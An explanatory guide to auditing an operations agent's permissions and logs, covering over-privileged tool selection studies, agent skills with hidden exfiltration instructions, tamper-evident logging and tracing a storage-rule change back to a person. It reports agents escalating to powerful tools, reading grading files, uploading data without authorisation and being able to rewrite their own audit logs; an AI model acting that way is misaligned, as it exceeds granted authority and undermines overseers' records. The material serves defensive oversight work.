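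Usage records can also make an agent's needs look larger than they are, because the agent may use a powerful right when a weaker one would do. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered the model three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could complete it. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this. The simulation also injected temporary faults, such as connection errors, into calls to the lower-privilege tools. Yang and colleagues counted a task as over-privileged if the model used a higher-privilege tool within five turns while it still had an untried lower-privilege one.

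Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, reached 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The faults made a considerable difference. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to a higher-privilege tool in 13 tasks after trying one lower-privilege tool, and in 35 after trying two. Infrastructure tasks produced some of the highest rates.

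This result is a concern for an operations agent, whose work usually starts with something broken. The rates won't transfer directly to a company, because the simulation always included a weaker tool that could do the job, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. Still, the auditor shouldn't assume that the agent needed all nine permissions it used. For example, `ops-agent` queried the customer database to find out why an export had failed, but the job log might have been enough.

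Telling the model which tools are powerful helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran the 544 tasks on eight models with the privilege shown in each tool's description. This reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, whereas irrelevant information in the same format did not. On most models, however, showing the privilege mainly delayed the move to a stronger tool until the model had tried the ordinary ones. To be sure an agent won't use a right, a company has to revoke that right.

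### What a list of permissions leaves out

Rights that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. OpenAI gives the example of access to sensitive data combined with the ability to send messages outside the company. Similarly, `ops-agent` can read customer records and change who has access to stored files. Neither right publishes anything by itself, but the export that the agent repairs writes customers' charges to a file, and the agent can give other accounts access to that file.

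A less obvious pair is the right to edit the export script and the right to start the job. If the job runs under the scheduler's own account, the agent can do anything that account can do by writing it into the script, even though the account's rights don't appear among the agent's 40. For every right to change code or settings, the auditor needs to check which account will run the result.

Forty permissions make 780 pairs, too many for anyone to review carefully, and a dangerous chain may involve more than two permissions. Reducing the list to nine leaves 36 pairs. For a longer list, the auditor can group the rights by what they allow (reading sensitive data, sending data out, running code, changing access) and examine agents that hold rights from several groups.

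Lists of access rights also omit the details of an action. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticizes token scopes for this, because they limit the kind of operation but not the values the agent supplies. For example, the scope `rules.write` lets an agent give one auditor access to one file, but it also lets the agent open the whole file store to everyone in the company.

An agent may have permission to take an action that isn't part of its task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that people install to teach an agent a procedure. For example, a skill called deep-work records a user's work sessions and charts them, but its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history. An agent that may read local files and use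 the network already has permission to do all of this.

Wu and colleagues count an action as over-privileged if the user's request didn't authorise it or the agent could complete the task without it. Their software generates tasks that suit each skill and runs them, then removes the suspicious action and runs them again. A language model judges whether the tasks still succeed. Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, 8,328 contained a suspicious action, and the software confirmed 6,590 of these as over-privileged, just under 10% of all the skills. People checked a sample of 300 confirmed skills and upheld about 94% after weighting.

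In 5,541 of the confirmed skills, the excess came at least partly from the written instructions, so an auditor who reads only the scripts and permissions would miss much of it. The software also triggered over-privileged behaviour in 7,033 of 16,743 generated tasks. It derived these tasks from the skills' own structure, so this isn't the rate users would encounter.

A list of permissions also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may gain a write action in an update. With MCP, this can happen without anyone at the company changing a permission, because agents can discover a server's tools as they run. Suppose the customer database tool has a key that can modify records but offers agents only a search function. If an update adds an editing function, `ops-agent` can then alter customer data, even though the tool's key hasn't changed since the last review. *MCP-38* also describes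 permissions building up more slowly, as new features add permissions that nobody removes when the features disappear.

OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the responsible owner has reviewed them. The harness can help detect new actions. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, it records a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of each tool's description when it loads the tool. If the hash differs from the one on file, the description has changed since the review. This won't detect a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that no central authority checks whether MCP tool descriptions fully describe what the tools do.

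### How much harm the rights allow

Two agents with 40 permissions each can pose very different risks. OpenAI suggests comparing agents on three measures. An agent's *reachable surface* is all the data and systems it can reach, the actions it can take and the places it could send information. Its *effective blast radius* is the harm it could still cause with the security controls working. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result it could bring about before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

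The reachable surface of `ops-agent` includes the job scheduler, customer database, script store and file storage. It also includes whatever the scheduler's account can reach and every account that a storage rule could admit. If a company-wide policy that the agent can't change prevents anyone from opening the billing files to outsiders, the effective blast radius for that route shrinks from a public leak to exposure within the company.

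The maximum completed effect depends on where the agent has to stop. If the harness holds every change to a storage rule until a person decides on it, the agent can still read customer records before that point. OpenAI notes that a later approval doesn't undo a sensitive read or prevent disclosure by another permitted route. `ops-agent` has such a route because it could edit the export script to send the data elsewhere and then start the job. To block this, the company would also need to require an independent decision before changes to production code, or use a network control to restrict where the job can send data.

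OpenAI gives no scale for these measures, and two auditors could rate the same agent differently. The measures still help auditors decide which agents to review first and check whether a proposed control would reduce the harm or only close one of several routes to it.

### Renewing, narrowing and revoking rights

There is no settled method for deciding which rights an agent should keep. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege, which means granting only the rights a job requires, when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions at deployment. They also asked how to tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. Even if the user is entitled to see each source separately, the combination might reveal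 something more sensitive.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk Galluzzo is due to give in November. According to a NIST post based on the comments, many of the challenges are ones that have troubled identity management for decades. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with example implementations, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives the project's status as soliciting comments. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the term the page now uses in place of AI.) NIST is also developing control overlays, which adapt its general security controls to particular kinds of system. The proposed set includes overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

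Researchers have proposed setting an agent's rights separately for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for giving people rights by role because nobody could reissue them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which rights the task requires when it is assigned. The agent never receives credentials the task doesn't require, so it can't misuse them, however capable it is and whatever it has read.

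The idea is attractive, but the evidence for it is preliminary. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* uses 600 synthetic tasks and only 15 permissions. It also leaves out fully autonomous agents, which have no employee's role to derive their rights from. The approach might therefore suit Dana's request but not the scheduled run.

A task may not have a single smallest set of rights, either. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the scopes that Google publishes for 517 programming interfaces. Where Google lists several scopes for an operation, the developer can choose any one of them. One scope might allow reading every file, while another allows reading and editing the files in one folder. Either could be enough to read a file in that folder, but each also grants rights the task doesn't need, and someone has to decide which extra rights matter less.

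Asking ordinary users to make such choices may not work well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports a controlled comparison with 113 people who had no professional software background. Rules that users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either alternative, one of which kept a person in the loop while the agent worked. The agent's owner and the security team are probably better placed to write the rules, although the study didn't test either group.

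A company can also cap what agents may do, regardless of who is asking. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a production system in which human operators can obtain temporary rights to change the core platform. An agent acting for an operator may only read the platform, while the workflow engine, which is separate from the agents, may read and change it. Such a cap is easy to audit, but an agent that diagnoses a fault in the core platform cannot repair it.

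For `ops-agent`, the owner might renew the rights to read logs and restart jobs, and limit access to customer records to the fields the export uses. The owner could grant the rights to edit scripts and change storage rules only temporarily, for a single repair. Of the 31 unused permissions, the owner could keep the emergency ones available on request and revoke the rest.

Both changes to the storage rule would remain in force after all this, so the accounts they admitted could still open the billing files. The agent's list of permissions would not show this. The auditor therefore has to review the changes the agent has already made and ask the file store's owner which should stay.

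## What is recorded when an agent uses a tool

Both changes to the storage rule left traces outside the file store. A tool call passes through several systems between the model and the thing it changes, and up to five of them can log it. The table shows what each might record after Dana's request, assuming the agent presents a delegated token and its harness runs on a company server.

| Recording point | What it might record | Who controls the record |
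|---|---|---|
| Harness | Dana's request, the proposed rule, what allowed the call, the result | The team running the agent, or its provider |
| Identity provider | A token issued for Dana and `ops-agent`, valid for file storage | The identity team |
| Operating system | A connection from the harness's server to the tool gateway | The server's administrators |
| Tool gateway | A request to change a rule, and the policy that let it through | The platform or security team |
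| File storage | A changed rule, under the names of Dana and `ops-agent` | The storage owner, or a cloud provider |

### What each system can and can't record

The identity provider issues the agent's tokens, so its records are good evidence that `ops-agent` obtained a token for changing storage rules at a certain time. They don't show whether or how often the agent used the token, because the agent presents it elsewhere.

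The file store has the best evidence of the change itself, because nobody can widen the rule without going through the store. But the store receives only a request and a token. Dana's sentence, the job log the agent read beforehand, and any approval Dana gave all stay in the harness.

A tool gateway is a server that sits between agents and their tools and checks each call against the company's policy. According to OpenAI's enterprise guide, the gateway's log can show which action an agent attempted and with what authority. That includes calls the gateway refused, which never reach the tool. The log can't include calls that bypass the gateway. For example, an agent that can run commands on its server might find a storage key there and use it to contact a file store directly.

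At a lower level, programs ask the operating system to open files, start other programs and use the network. Each request is a system call, and Linux can log these calls with a tool called auditd. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), which proposes a way of logging agents on personal computers, points out that auditd can't connect a system call to an agent's action. It can record that a process wrote to a file, but not that a particular agent edited the export script under a particular permission. Its logs are also plain text files, which anyone with full administrator rights can edit without leaving a trace.

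Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) get considerably more from this level in *AgentSpy*. They run an agent in an isolated virtual machine and record the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. In their example, an agent runs a helper script that reads a folder of private keys and uploads them. The agent's transcript, the log of its own steps, contains only one command, while the system-level record contains each file the script read and the host it contacted.

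This kind of record shows behaviour that a successful result would hide. Bühler and colleagues gave agents 77 tasks, three times each. Of the cases where all three runs passed the tests, 18% included activity unrelated to the task, and in 7% the agent had read the files used to grade its work. Monitoring made no significant difference to the running time.

Even so, the record covers only one machine. When `ops-agent` reruns the export, the scheduler may run the edited script on another server, and only monitoring on that server would show what the script does. The operating system also has no information about who asked for the work or whether anyone approved it.

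The harness can record the most, because it handles the person's request, the model's replies and every tool call. It is also the least independent source, because the same software carries out the actions and records them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program that runs its coding agent, Claude Code, also produces the log and sends it to a collector the operator chooses. When a harness starts a script, it can usually record only the command and whatever output comes back.

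### What happened and what someone asked for

System logs record effects, and different requests could lead to the same effect. OpenAI therefore uses harness logs alongside system logs when its endpoint monitoring flags unusual activity by its coding agent, Codex. The harness logs record the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions, and any network connections that company policy blocked.

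Bühler and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site without authorisation. The agent already had the correct data on its own machine and uploaded it only to obtain a web address that its browser tool could cite. An investigator who saw only the network log could reasonably suspect theft. The agent's purpose doesn't make the upload acceptable, but it changes what needs to be fixed, because the cause was a citation requirement rather than a stolen credential.

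The same applies to the storage rule. The file store's two entries look alike, but the harness log contains Dana's request for the first and whatever instruction the schedule supplied for the second. If the harness also logs the results of tool calls, an investigator can check whether the agent read something suspicious shortly before it widened the rule.

A harness log doesn't reliably show why the model chose an action, though. Models often produce text that looks like reasoning, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves it out of its design. The paper argues that this text varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The design instead records the proposed and executed actions in separate fields. If the model proposed access for one auditor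 and the storage tool opened the folder to a whole department, comparing the two fields would reveal the difference.

### The minimum record

OpenAI's enterprise guide lists six kinds of evidence that a company should collect at a minimum. The table applies them to Dana's case.

| Evidence | For the first rule change | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the work, which agent did it and for what task | Dana, `ops-agent`, repairing the export | Harness, identity provider |
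| Relevant context and policy, with sensitive content reduced or removed | The error in the job log, the policy on storage rules | Harness, gateway |
| The tool action and its destination | Widening an access rule in file storage | Harness, gateway |
| Required approvals and enforcement decisions | Whether the change needed approval, and what allowed it | Harness, gateway |
| The result and its material effect | The call succeeded, and twelve more accounts can open the files | File storage |
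| Correlation with existing security logs | A correlation identifier in each system's entry | All five |

This adds the task, the approvals and the effect to NIST's list for systems in general. The effect is easy to overlook. For example, a tool that changes a storage rule may return only a success code, so somebody has to compare the old and new rules to find out that twelve accounts gained access.

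OpenAI also wants responders to be able to tell whether an action was blocked or completed. An alert that `ops-agent` tried to make the billing files public is worrying either way, but the company only needs to secure the files if the attempt succeeded.

The list doesn't specify individual fields, so two companies could both claim to meet it with records of very different quality.

### Measuring coverage and fidelity

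*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how much an auditor could recover from a record. The measures apply to policy-relevant actions, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents. Each organisation decides which actions count as policy-relevant.

Let n be the number of policy-relevant actions that took place and r the number for which the record contains at least one field. The Action Coverage Rate is the share of actions that left any trace:

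ACR = r / n

Record Fidelity measures the detail in the entries that exist. For each recorded action, f is the number of fields an auditor needs to reconstruct its effect, and g is the number of those fields in the record. The measure is the average of g/f:

RF = (g₁/f₁ + g₂/f₂ + … + gᵣ/fᵣ) / r

If no policy-relevant action took place, both measures are 1 by convention, because nothing is missing. If such actions took place and the record contains none of them, RF is 0.

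Suppose an auditor at Dana's company needs five fields for each tool call: the caller, the action, the target, the arguments (the values supplied with the call) and the result. Without the harness log, the auditor would have to rely on the other systems' records, which might contain the following.

| Tool call | Fields recorded | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the job log | 0 of 5 | The whole entry |
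| Queries the customer database | 2 of 5 | Target, arguments, result |
| Edits the export script | 4 of 5 | Arguments (the new text) |
| Widens the storage rule | 4 of 5 | Arguments (the new rule) |
| Reruns the job | 5 of 5 | Nothing |

Four of the five calls left a trace, so ACR = 4/5 = 0.8. For those four, RF = (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1) / 4 = 0.75.

An organisation needs both figures, because either can mislead by itself. If the database stopped logging queries, ACR would fall to 0.6, but RF would rise to about 0.87, since the poorest entry would no longer count towards the average. A log that includes every tool call but records only the tool's name would have an ACR of 1 and an RF close to 0.

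Averages also weight every field equally. The storage entry has four of its five fields, but the missing one would show who gained access. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that is absent from every relevant entry, nobody can determine from the record whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. Suppose company policy lets agents give only finance staff access to billing files. An auditor with this record would have to answer "undecidable", which Nian and colleagues treat as a separate outcome from compliance and violation.

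ACR is hard to calculate in practice because an incomplete log can provide r but not n, the number of actions that really took place. A company could have the agent perform a known set of actions in a test, which gives an exact answer for that test only. It could also compare the harness log with the logs of the systems the agent used, but this misses any action absent from both.

Nian and colleagues don't report ACR or RF for any real system or say what values are good enough. They offer less direct evidence from a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most (64%) concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. A project with basic security flaws probably doesn't keep trustworthy records either, but the scan didn't check this.

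The research group that built the scanner also built Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls before they run, checks them against a policy and logs them. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify the immediate caller but only part of the chain behind it. Because one group built both tools, independent replication would be welcome, and nobody has yet shown a complete audit of a deployed system using this method.

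Fields also need to be searchable by software. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and looked for the policy check on a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search on a dedicated policy field returned only the correct entry. The difference is partly due to the crude text search, and an experienced analyst with a good log system would do better.

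### Protecting the record from changes

A detailed log is of little use if the agent or an intruder can rewrite it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents write their own audit logs and lack tamper-proof auditing. An agent's tools may therefore be able to alter the record of what it did.

Nian and colleagues grade protection on a scale from 0 to 3:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries unnoticed.
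- Level 1: the log accepts new entries, but nobody can delete or reorder old ones.
- Level 2: a hash connects each entry to the one before it.
- Level 3: digital signatures also let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

Independent collection is the simplest improvement and should usually come first. The harness immediately sends each entry to a separate machine, where the agent's account can add entries but can't change or delete them. Different people should administer that machine, because otherwise a privileged agent or the engineer who asked for the work might have rights over the agent's log store. If an intruder later takes over the harness, the entries already sent remain intact.

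Signing logs late weakens this protection. If a company signs its logs every Friday, the signature can reveal changes made to Monday's entries after the signing, but not changes made earlier in the week.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 4, which records the change to the storage rule, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 5. An intruder could recalculate entry 5 and every later entry to hide the edit, but anyone else who had already saved a later hash could still detect it.

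Checking one entry in a chain means working through the others. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that entry 4 belongs to the log, the company supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry to the root. In Zhang's tests, the proof for a log of 10,000 entries took 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. An outside auditor with a trusted copy of the root can check the entry without seeing the other 9,999.

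Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what each layer detects by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions, including the last two entries.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle tree | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
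| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed tampering at one position in ten because the final entry has no successor to contain its hash. The Merkle tree covered that entry too, because it commits to the hashes of each batch of 100 events. Neither could detect a second version of the log, since somebody who shows one history to the auditors and another to a customer can make both internally consistent. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore publish the root of each batch, linked to the previous root, on a public blockchain. Any version that doesn't match the published root must differ from the original.

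The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record an event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds because the software was closing a batch and signing its root. These timings come mainly from simulated events, although a replay of 38 events from real coding tasks showed a similar pattern. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events on a low-cost network would cost an estimated $2.30, assuming particular fees and exchange rates.

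Zhang's PunkGo, a program that checks agents' actions and stores them in a Merkle-tree log, took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled about 400 actions a second. These figures cover the whole process from checking an action's permissions to saving the result, so they aren't directly comparable with measurements of only part of it. Saving takes most of the time. PunkGo also slows down as its log grows, because it loads every hash each time it produces a proof. Producing a proof took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries, and a test with 100,000 was impractical.

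None of these delays would be noticeable in an agent that waits seconds for each model response, so speed is a weak reason to leave a log unprotected. But most companies don't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage that prevents overwriting is enough for an internal audit. Publishing the roots becomes worthwhile when two organisations dispute what an agent did and hadn't agreed on who would keep the record.

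### What a protected log can't prove

These methods protect only entries that exist. If the storage change never reached the recorder, every hash in the log will still be correct. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their chain of roots would reveal a missing batch, but not an event that the software left out when writing a batch. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove it is running an approved, unmodified program. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they haven't built it and don't claim it would guarantee completeness.

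An entry can also be false from the start. With PunkGo, the agent runs a command itself and submits the result, and PunkGo checks that the submission has the right format. The log can therefore prove that `ops-agent` claimed to have widened the rule for one auditor, but not that the claim is true. PunkGo also can't prevent someone with full control of the machine from stopping it and rebuilding the whole log. After such a takeover, new entries in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system can't be trusted either.

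Some systems deliberately leave refused actions out of the log. In one of Zhang's tests, an agent submitted 20 actions, and PunkGo rejected five for exceeding the agent's permissions. The log contained only the other 15. Zhang considers this correct because PunkGo is designed to record only actions that pass the permission check. For a security team, the omission is serious because repeated attempts to exceed permissions may be the earliest sign of an attack.

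The best available way to check that a log is complete is to compare it with an independent one. If the file store's log shows a rule change at 2:14 a.m. and the harness log has no matching tool call, either the harness failed to record the call or something else made the change with the agent's credential. The comparison works only if different people control the two logs, because otherwise one intruder could remove both entries.

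### Redaction and staff privacy

Some harnesses leave out the most useful fields by default. Claude Code can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements to other systems, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* tells administrators to turn on this export themselves. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, says the exported events omit prompts and tool arguments unless an administrator enables each of them. Every event still includes the user's email address and identifiers for the session and prompt. At Dana's company, such a log would show that she was using the agent when it called the storage tool, but it wouldn't contain her request or the new rule. OpenAI's published configuration for its own use of Codex turns prompt logging on.

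Redacted records can also contain more than an administrator expects. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork, a separate Anthropic agent, exports nothing until an administrator sets a destination. After that, the export always includes email addresses, the paths of connected folders and error messages, whatever the content setting. An error message may repeat part of the request that caused it, so Anthropic suggests filtering at the collector. Sessions started on the web or in the mobile app carry only metadata, so a company could have full records of one employee's work and almost none of another's.

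Cautious defaults are reasonable because people tell agents things they would never type into a database client. A full log of prompts shows what each employee was working on, what they didn't understand and perhaps their opinion of their manager. In its guide, OpenAI warns that prompts and context can create privacy obligations, and advises companies to keep decision data and references to content while minimising the content itself. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with the data minimisation principle in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but they don't establish which privacy measures would leave enough detail for an audit.

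A company can reduce the conflict by choosing how much detail to log for each tool. The arguments of a storage-rule change are mostly account names and permissions, which an investigation will almost certainly need, so there is little reason to redact them. For the customer database, the log could contain the query and the number of records returned but not the records themselves, though the query might need redaction if it includes a customer's name.

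Bindschaedler and colleagues offer another compromise, which keeps the content of events outside the hash chain and encrypts each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the content of the others, though metadata such as tool names and times stays readable. The scheme also assumes cooperation, because a court that obtained a batch's key could derive the key to every event in the batch.

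Separate keys could also help with requests to erase personal data. Deleting an entry from a hash chain looks like tampering, but if the company destroys the entry's key instead, the entry becomes unreadable and the hashes remain valid. Zhang proposes this for PunkGo but hasn't implemented it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the company would also have to destroy or replace the batch key, since anyone holding it could recreate the event's key. They leave open whether this satisfies the GDPR. The answer may depend on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining metadata reveals.

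### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for systems that it classes as high-risk. As Zhang summarises it, Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. Article 14 also requires human oversight, including the ability to interrupt the system. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering, so a plain log might satisfy it.

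According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Zhang, writing in February 2026, gives the earlier enforcement date of 2 August 2026.

Zhang also argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider who controls the log. Someone who runs an agent on a personal computer may be its provider, user and overseer at once, and nobody else can guarantee the record.

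An agent that repairs billing exports probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so Dana's company would have to choose its own retention period. Six months would be too short for records of changes to access rules, because a widened rule can stay in force for years. The company should keep the record of who asked for it at least as long as the rule lasts.

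## Tracing an access problem to a user, a workflow and a tool

An investigation into an agent's access usually starts from the effect. Suppose an alert at Dana's company shows that the rule on the billing files changed at 2:14 a.m., and the storage log lists only `ops-agent`. The investigator works backwards from that entry to the token, the agent, the tool call, the run it belonged to, the prompt or schedule that started the run, and a person accountable for it. Linking each record to the next requires a value that appears in both, which a correlation identifier provides.

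### From the alert back to a person

The investigator might collect six records for this change, simplified here:

```
A  file storage    02:14:07  rule.update      token=tk-81  request=rq-55  actor=ops-agent
B  identity        02:13:58  token.issued     token=tk-81  client=ops-agent  scope=rules.write
C  tool gateway    02:14:06  call.allowed     request=rq-55  call=tc-3f  tool=set_storage_rule
D  harness         02:14:05  tool.call        call=tc-3f  run=wf-204  prompt=p-12
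E  harness         02:10:01  prompt           prompt=p-12  run=wf-204  schedule=sch-9
F  schedule store  14 March  schedule.create  schedule=sch-9  created_by=tomas  owner=operations
```

1. Record A is the target system's event. The investigator saves the old and new versions of the rule and copies the token and request identifiers.
2. The token identifier leads to record B. The identity provider issued the token nine seconds before the change, and the record contains no user, so the agent was using its own authority.
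3. Record B also confirms the agent's identity. The company's inventory gives the owner of `ops-agent` and the server its harness runs on.
4. The request identifier leads to record C at the gateway, and the call identifier there leads to the harness's entry for the tool call, record D.
5. Record D belongs to workflow run `wf-204`, which is one execution of a task from start to finish.
6. The prompt identifier leads to record E, which shows that schedule `sch-9` supplied the prompt.
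7. Record F shows that Tomas created the schedule in March and that the operations team owns it.

For the previous day's change, the same steps would lead to Dana at step 6, because the harness recorded her request.

Stopping at Tomas's name would be unfair, because in March he may only have told the agent to repair failed exports, and a colleague may have edited the instruction since. The investigator should find the version in force at 2:10 a.m. and identify who last changed it, then ask the head of operations, who owns the agent, whether the change should stand. The case file needs separate entries for the schedule's author, its last editor and the agent's owner, because a single "user" field would not distinguish them.

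A request identifier narrows the search more than a token identifier does. If the agent made 30 calls with token `tk-81`, the token identifier leaves 30 candidates and the request identifier leaves one. Without either, the investigator has to match on time, which is risky when runs overlap or the servers' clocks differ by a few seconds. The investigator should record a match on time alone as a guess in the case file.

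If records A and B exist but the gateway and harness have no record of that request, the investigator should rule out a stolen credential before asking Tomas about his schedule.

The seven steps don't show who granted the agent `rules.write`, so the investigator has to look up that grant separately. Searching for all records with `wf-204` is also worthwhile. They belong to the same execution, so they would show whether the agent also read customer records or edited the export script that night.

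### The identifiers Claude Code exports

Claude Code exports several identifiers that could fill the places of `tc-3f`, `p-12` and `wf-204`. The table draws on Anthropic's monitoring documentation.

| Identifier | Records it connects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| `session.id` | All events in one session | A session may contain many unrelated requests |
| `prompt.id` | One prompt and every event until the next prompt | A person may not have written the prompt |
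| `tool_use_id` | The permission decision on a tool call and the call's result | Other systems don't normally receive it |
| `workflow.run_id` | Model requests and tool results from all agents in one workflow run | Absent from events outside such a run |
| Trace context | Claude Code's steps and the programs or remote tools they use | Off by default |

If `ops-agent` ran on Claude Code, a search for Dana's `prompt.id` would return the events from all five tool calls in her repair. A search for `session.id` would also return anything else she asked for in that session. The `tool_use_id` identifies a single call, such as the change to the storage rule. Claude Code also passes it to hooks, which are scripts that a company can have the harness run at set points, so a hook could copy the identifier into another log.

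The first four identifiers connect events inside the harness, and trace context connects those events to activity in other programs. It follows a web standard in which every step of a task carries the same trace identifier, along with the identifier of the step before it. When tracing is on, Claude Code puts this context in the `TRACEPARENT` environment variable for each shell command it runs. A script that reads the variable can attach its own records to the same trace. Claude Code also sends the context with its web requests to MCP servers, so a storage tool could log it beside the rule change.

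Companies can easily end up without this tracing. The feature is still in beta, and an administrator has to enable it. If the company then routes Claude Code's model requests through its own proxy, Claude Code stops passing on the trace context, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. The administrator has to set another variable to restore it. A company that runs its own proxy is likely to want these records.

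In non-interactive sessions, Claude Code also reads trace context from the program that started it, so a scheduler that records traces could connect the 2:10 a.m. start to everything the agent did afterwards. Interactive sessions ignore this context because they might inherit it from their environment by accident.

Claude Code numbers its events, but the count restarts with each new process, so in a resumed session a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic recommends sorting events by timestamp and using the number only to order events that share a timestamp.

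Some events never reach the harness log. According to Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude Code, the program exports logs and traces every five seconds by default, and killing the process loses any records not yet exported. If the collector is unreachable, the agent keeps working and the program drops the records without reporting an error. The last tool call before a crash may therefore be missing from the harness log, although the target system has a record of it.

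### An email sent by an assistive agent

Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, published by the security company Red Canary, uses a test to follow part of this chain through Microsoft's logs. Graeber gave an agent permission to act for his account. Microsoft calls an agent that works on demand for a signed-in user an assistive agent. The agent identity then sent an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" to an outside address, and Graeber investigated it as a suspicious message.

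He joined three logs.

| Log | Fields that join it to the others | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange, the mail system | `UniqueTokenId`, `ClientRequestId` | Recipient, subject, user and agent identifier |
| Microsoft Graph activity | `SignInActivityId`, `ClientRequestId` | The request that sent the email and its source address |
| Non-interactive user sign-ins | `UniqueTokenIdentifier` | The agent's name, its permissions and evidence that it acted for a user |

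The first field in each row holds the same token identifier under a different name. The Graph record also has a field called `UniqueTokenId`, the name Exchange uses, but it was empty in this case, so joining the two logs on that field name would have returned no matches. `ClientRequestId` is more specific than the token because it identifies the individual request.

The Exchange log recorded an internet address belonging to Microsoft, while the Graph log recorded the address the request had actually come from. Someone who relied on Exchange alone could have looked for an intruder inside Microsoft's network or wrongly dismissed the email as routine system traffic.

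The timestamps don't match neatly either. The agent sent the email at 15:27:05, 20 seconds after the sign-in at 15:26:45. But the log entry for the sign-in was generated at 15:28:55, almost two minutes after the email, and the token's issue time in the other logs is 15:21:45, five minutes before the sign-in. Searching for the token identifier finds the sign-in, which a search for log entries generated shortly before the email would have missed.

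None of the logs has a field for how the agent signed in. Graeber worked out the sign-in method by producing each kind of sign-in himself and comparing the results. The `agentType` field is `agenticAppInstance` for all three kinds.

| How the agent acted | Sign-in log | `agentSubjectType` |
|---|---|---|
| Under its own identity | Service principal | Not needed to identify this case |
| Through a user account made for it | Non-interactive user | `agentIDuser` |
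| On behalf of a person | Non-interactive user | `notAgentic` |

The value `notAgentic` is easy to misread. It describes the person whose authority the agent used and doesn't mean that no agent took part.

A fourth log showed how the agent got its permission. About 21 minutes before the email, Entra recorded an "Add delegated permission grant" event for the agent's blueprint. The event contained Graeber's username, but the initiator's display name was "Azure ESTS Service". In a report that listed only display names, his consent would have appeared to come from a Microsoft service.

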